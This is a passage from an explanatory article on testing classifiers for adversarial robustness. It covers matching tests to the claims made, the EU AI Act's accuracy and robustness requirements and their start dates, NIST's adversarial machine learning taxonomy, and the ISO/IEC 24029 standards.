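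The changes used to test a classifier should match the claim being made. To support a claim of security, a report needs a worst-case test over the changes a plausible attacker can make, and it can include an ℓp test as a common benchmark. If the claim is reliability in bad weather or with noisy sensors, the report should test random and natural changes. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing rotations, common corruptions and random noise for any defence that claims general robustness, as long as its designers did not train on those changes. A report should never label accuracy under random changes "adversarial accuracy", because it can be far higher than accuracy under worst-case changes.

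### What laws and standards require

Cinà and colleagues cite the EU AI Act as one reason that reliable tests now matter outside research. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires them to include the robustness and cybersecurity levels they tested. Article 15 also requires protection against attempts to exploit a system's weaknesses, including, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples.

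The Act sets no minimum adversarial accuracy, norm or budget. A provider could therefore declare only clean accuracy as its accuracy metric and describe robustness in some other way. Declarations would then be as hard to compare as research papers are. Under Article 15, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

These duties do not apply yet. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026).

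The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in 2025. It is voluntary guidance and sets no pass mark. NIST calls attacks with adversarial examples "evasion attacks" and classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The threat model in the format above covers the same three things, so a report could describe it in NIST's terms without changing its content.

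The ISO/IEC 24029 series addresses the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess it. Part 2, a standard from 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proofs and include interval bounds. A report that cites the series should state whether each of its figures comes from a statistical, formal or empirical method. Accuracy under AutoAttack, for example, is an empirical result.
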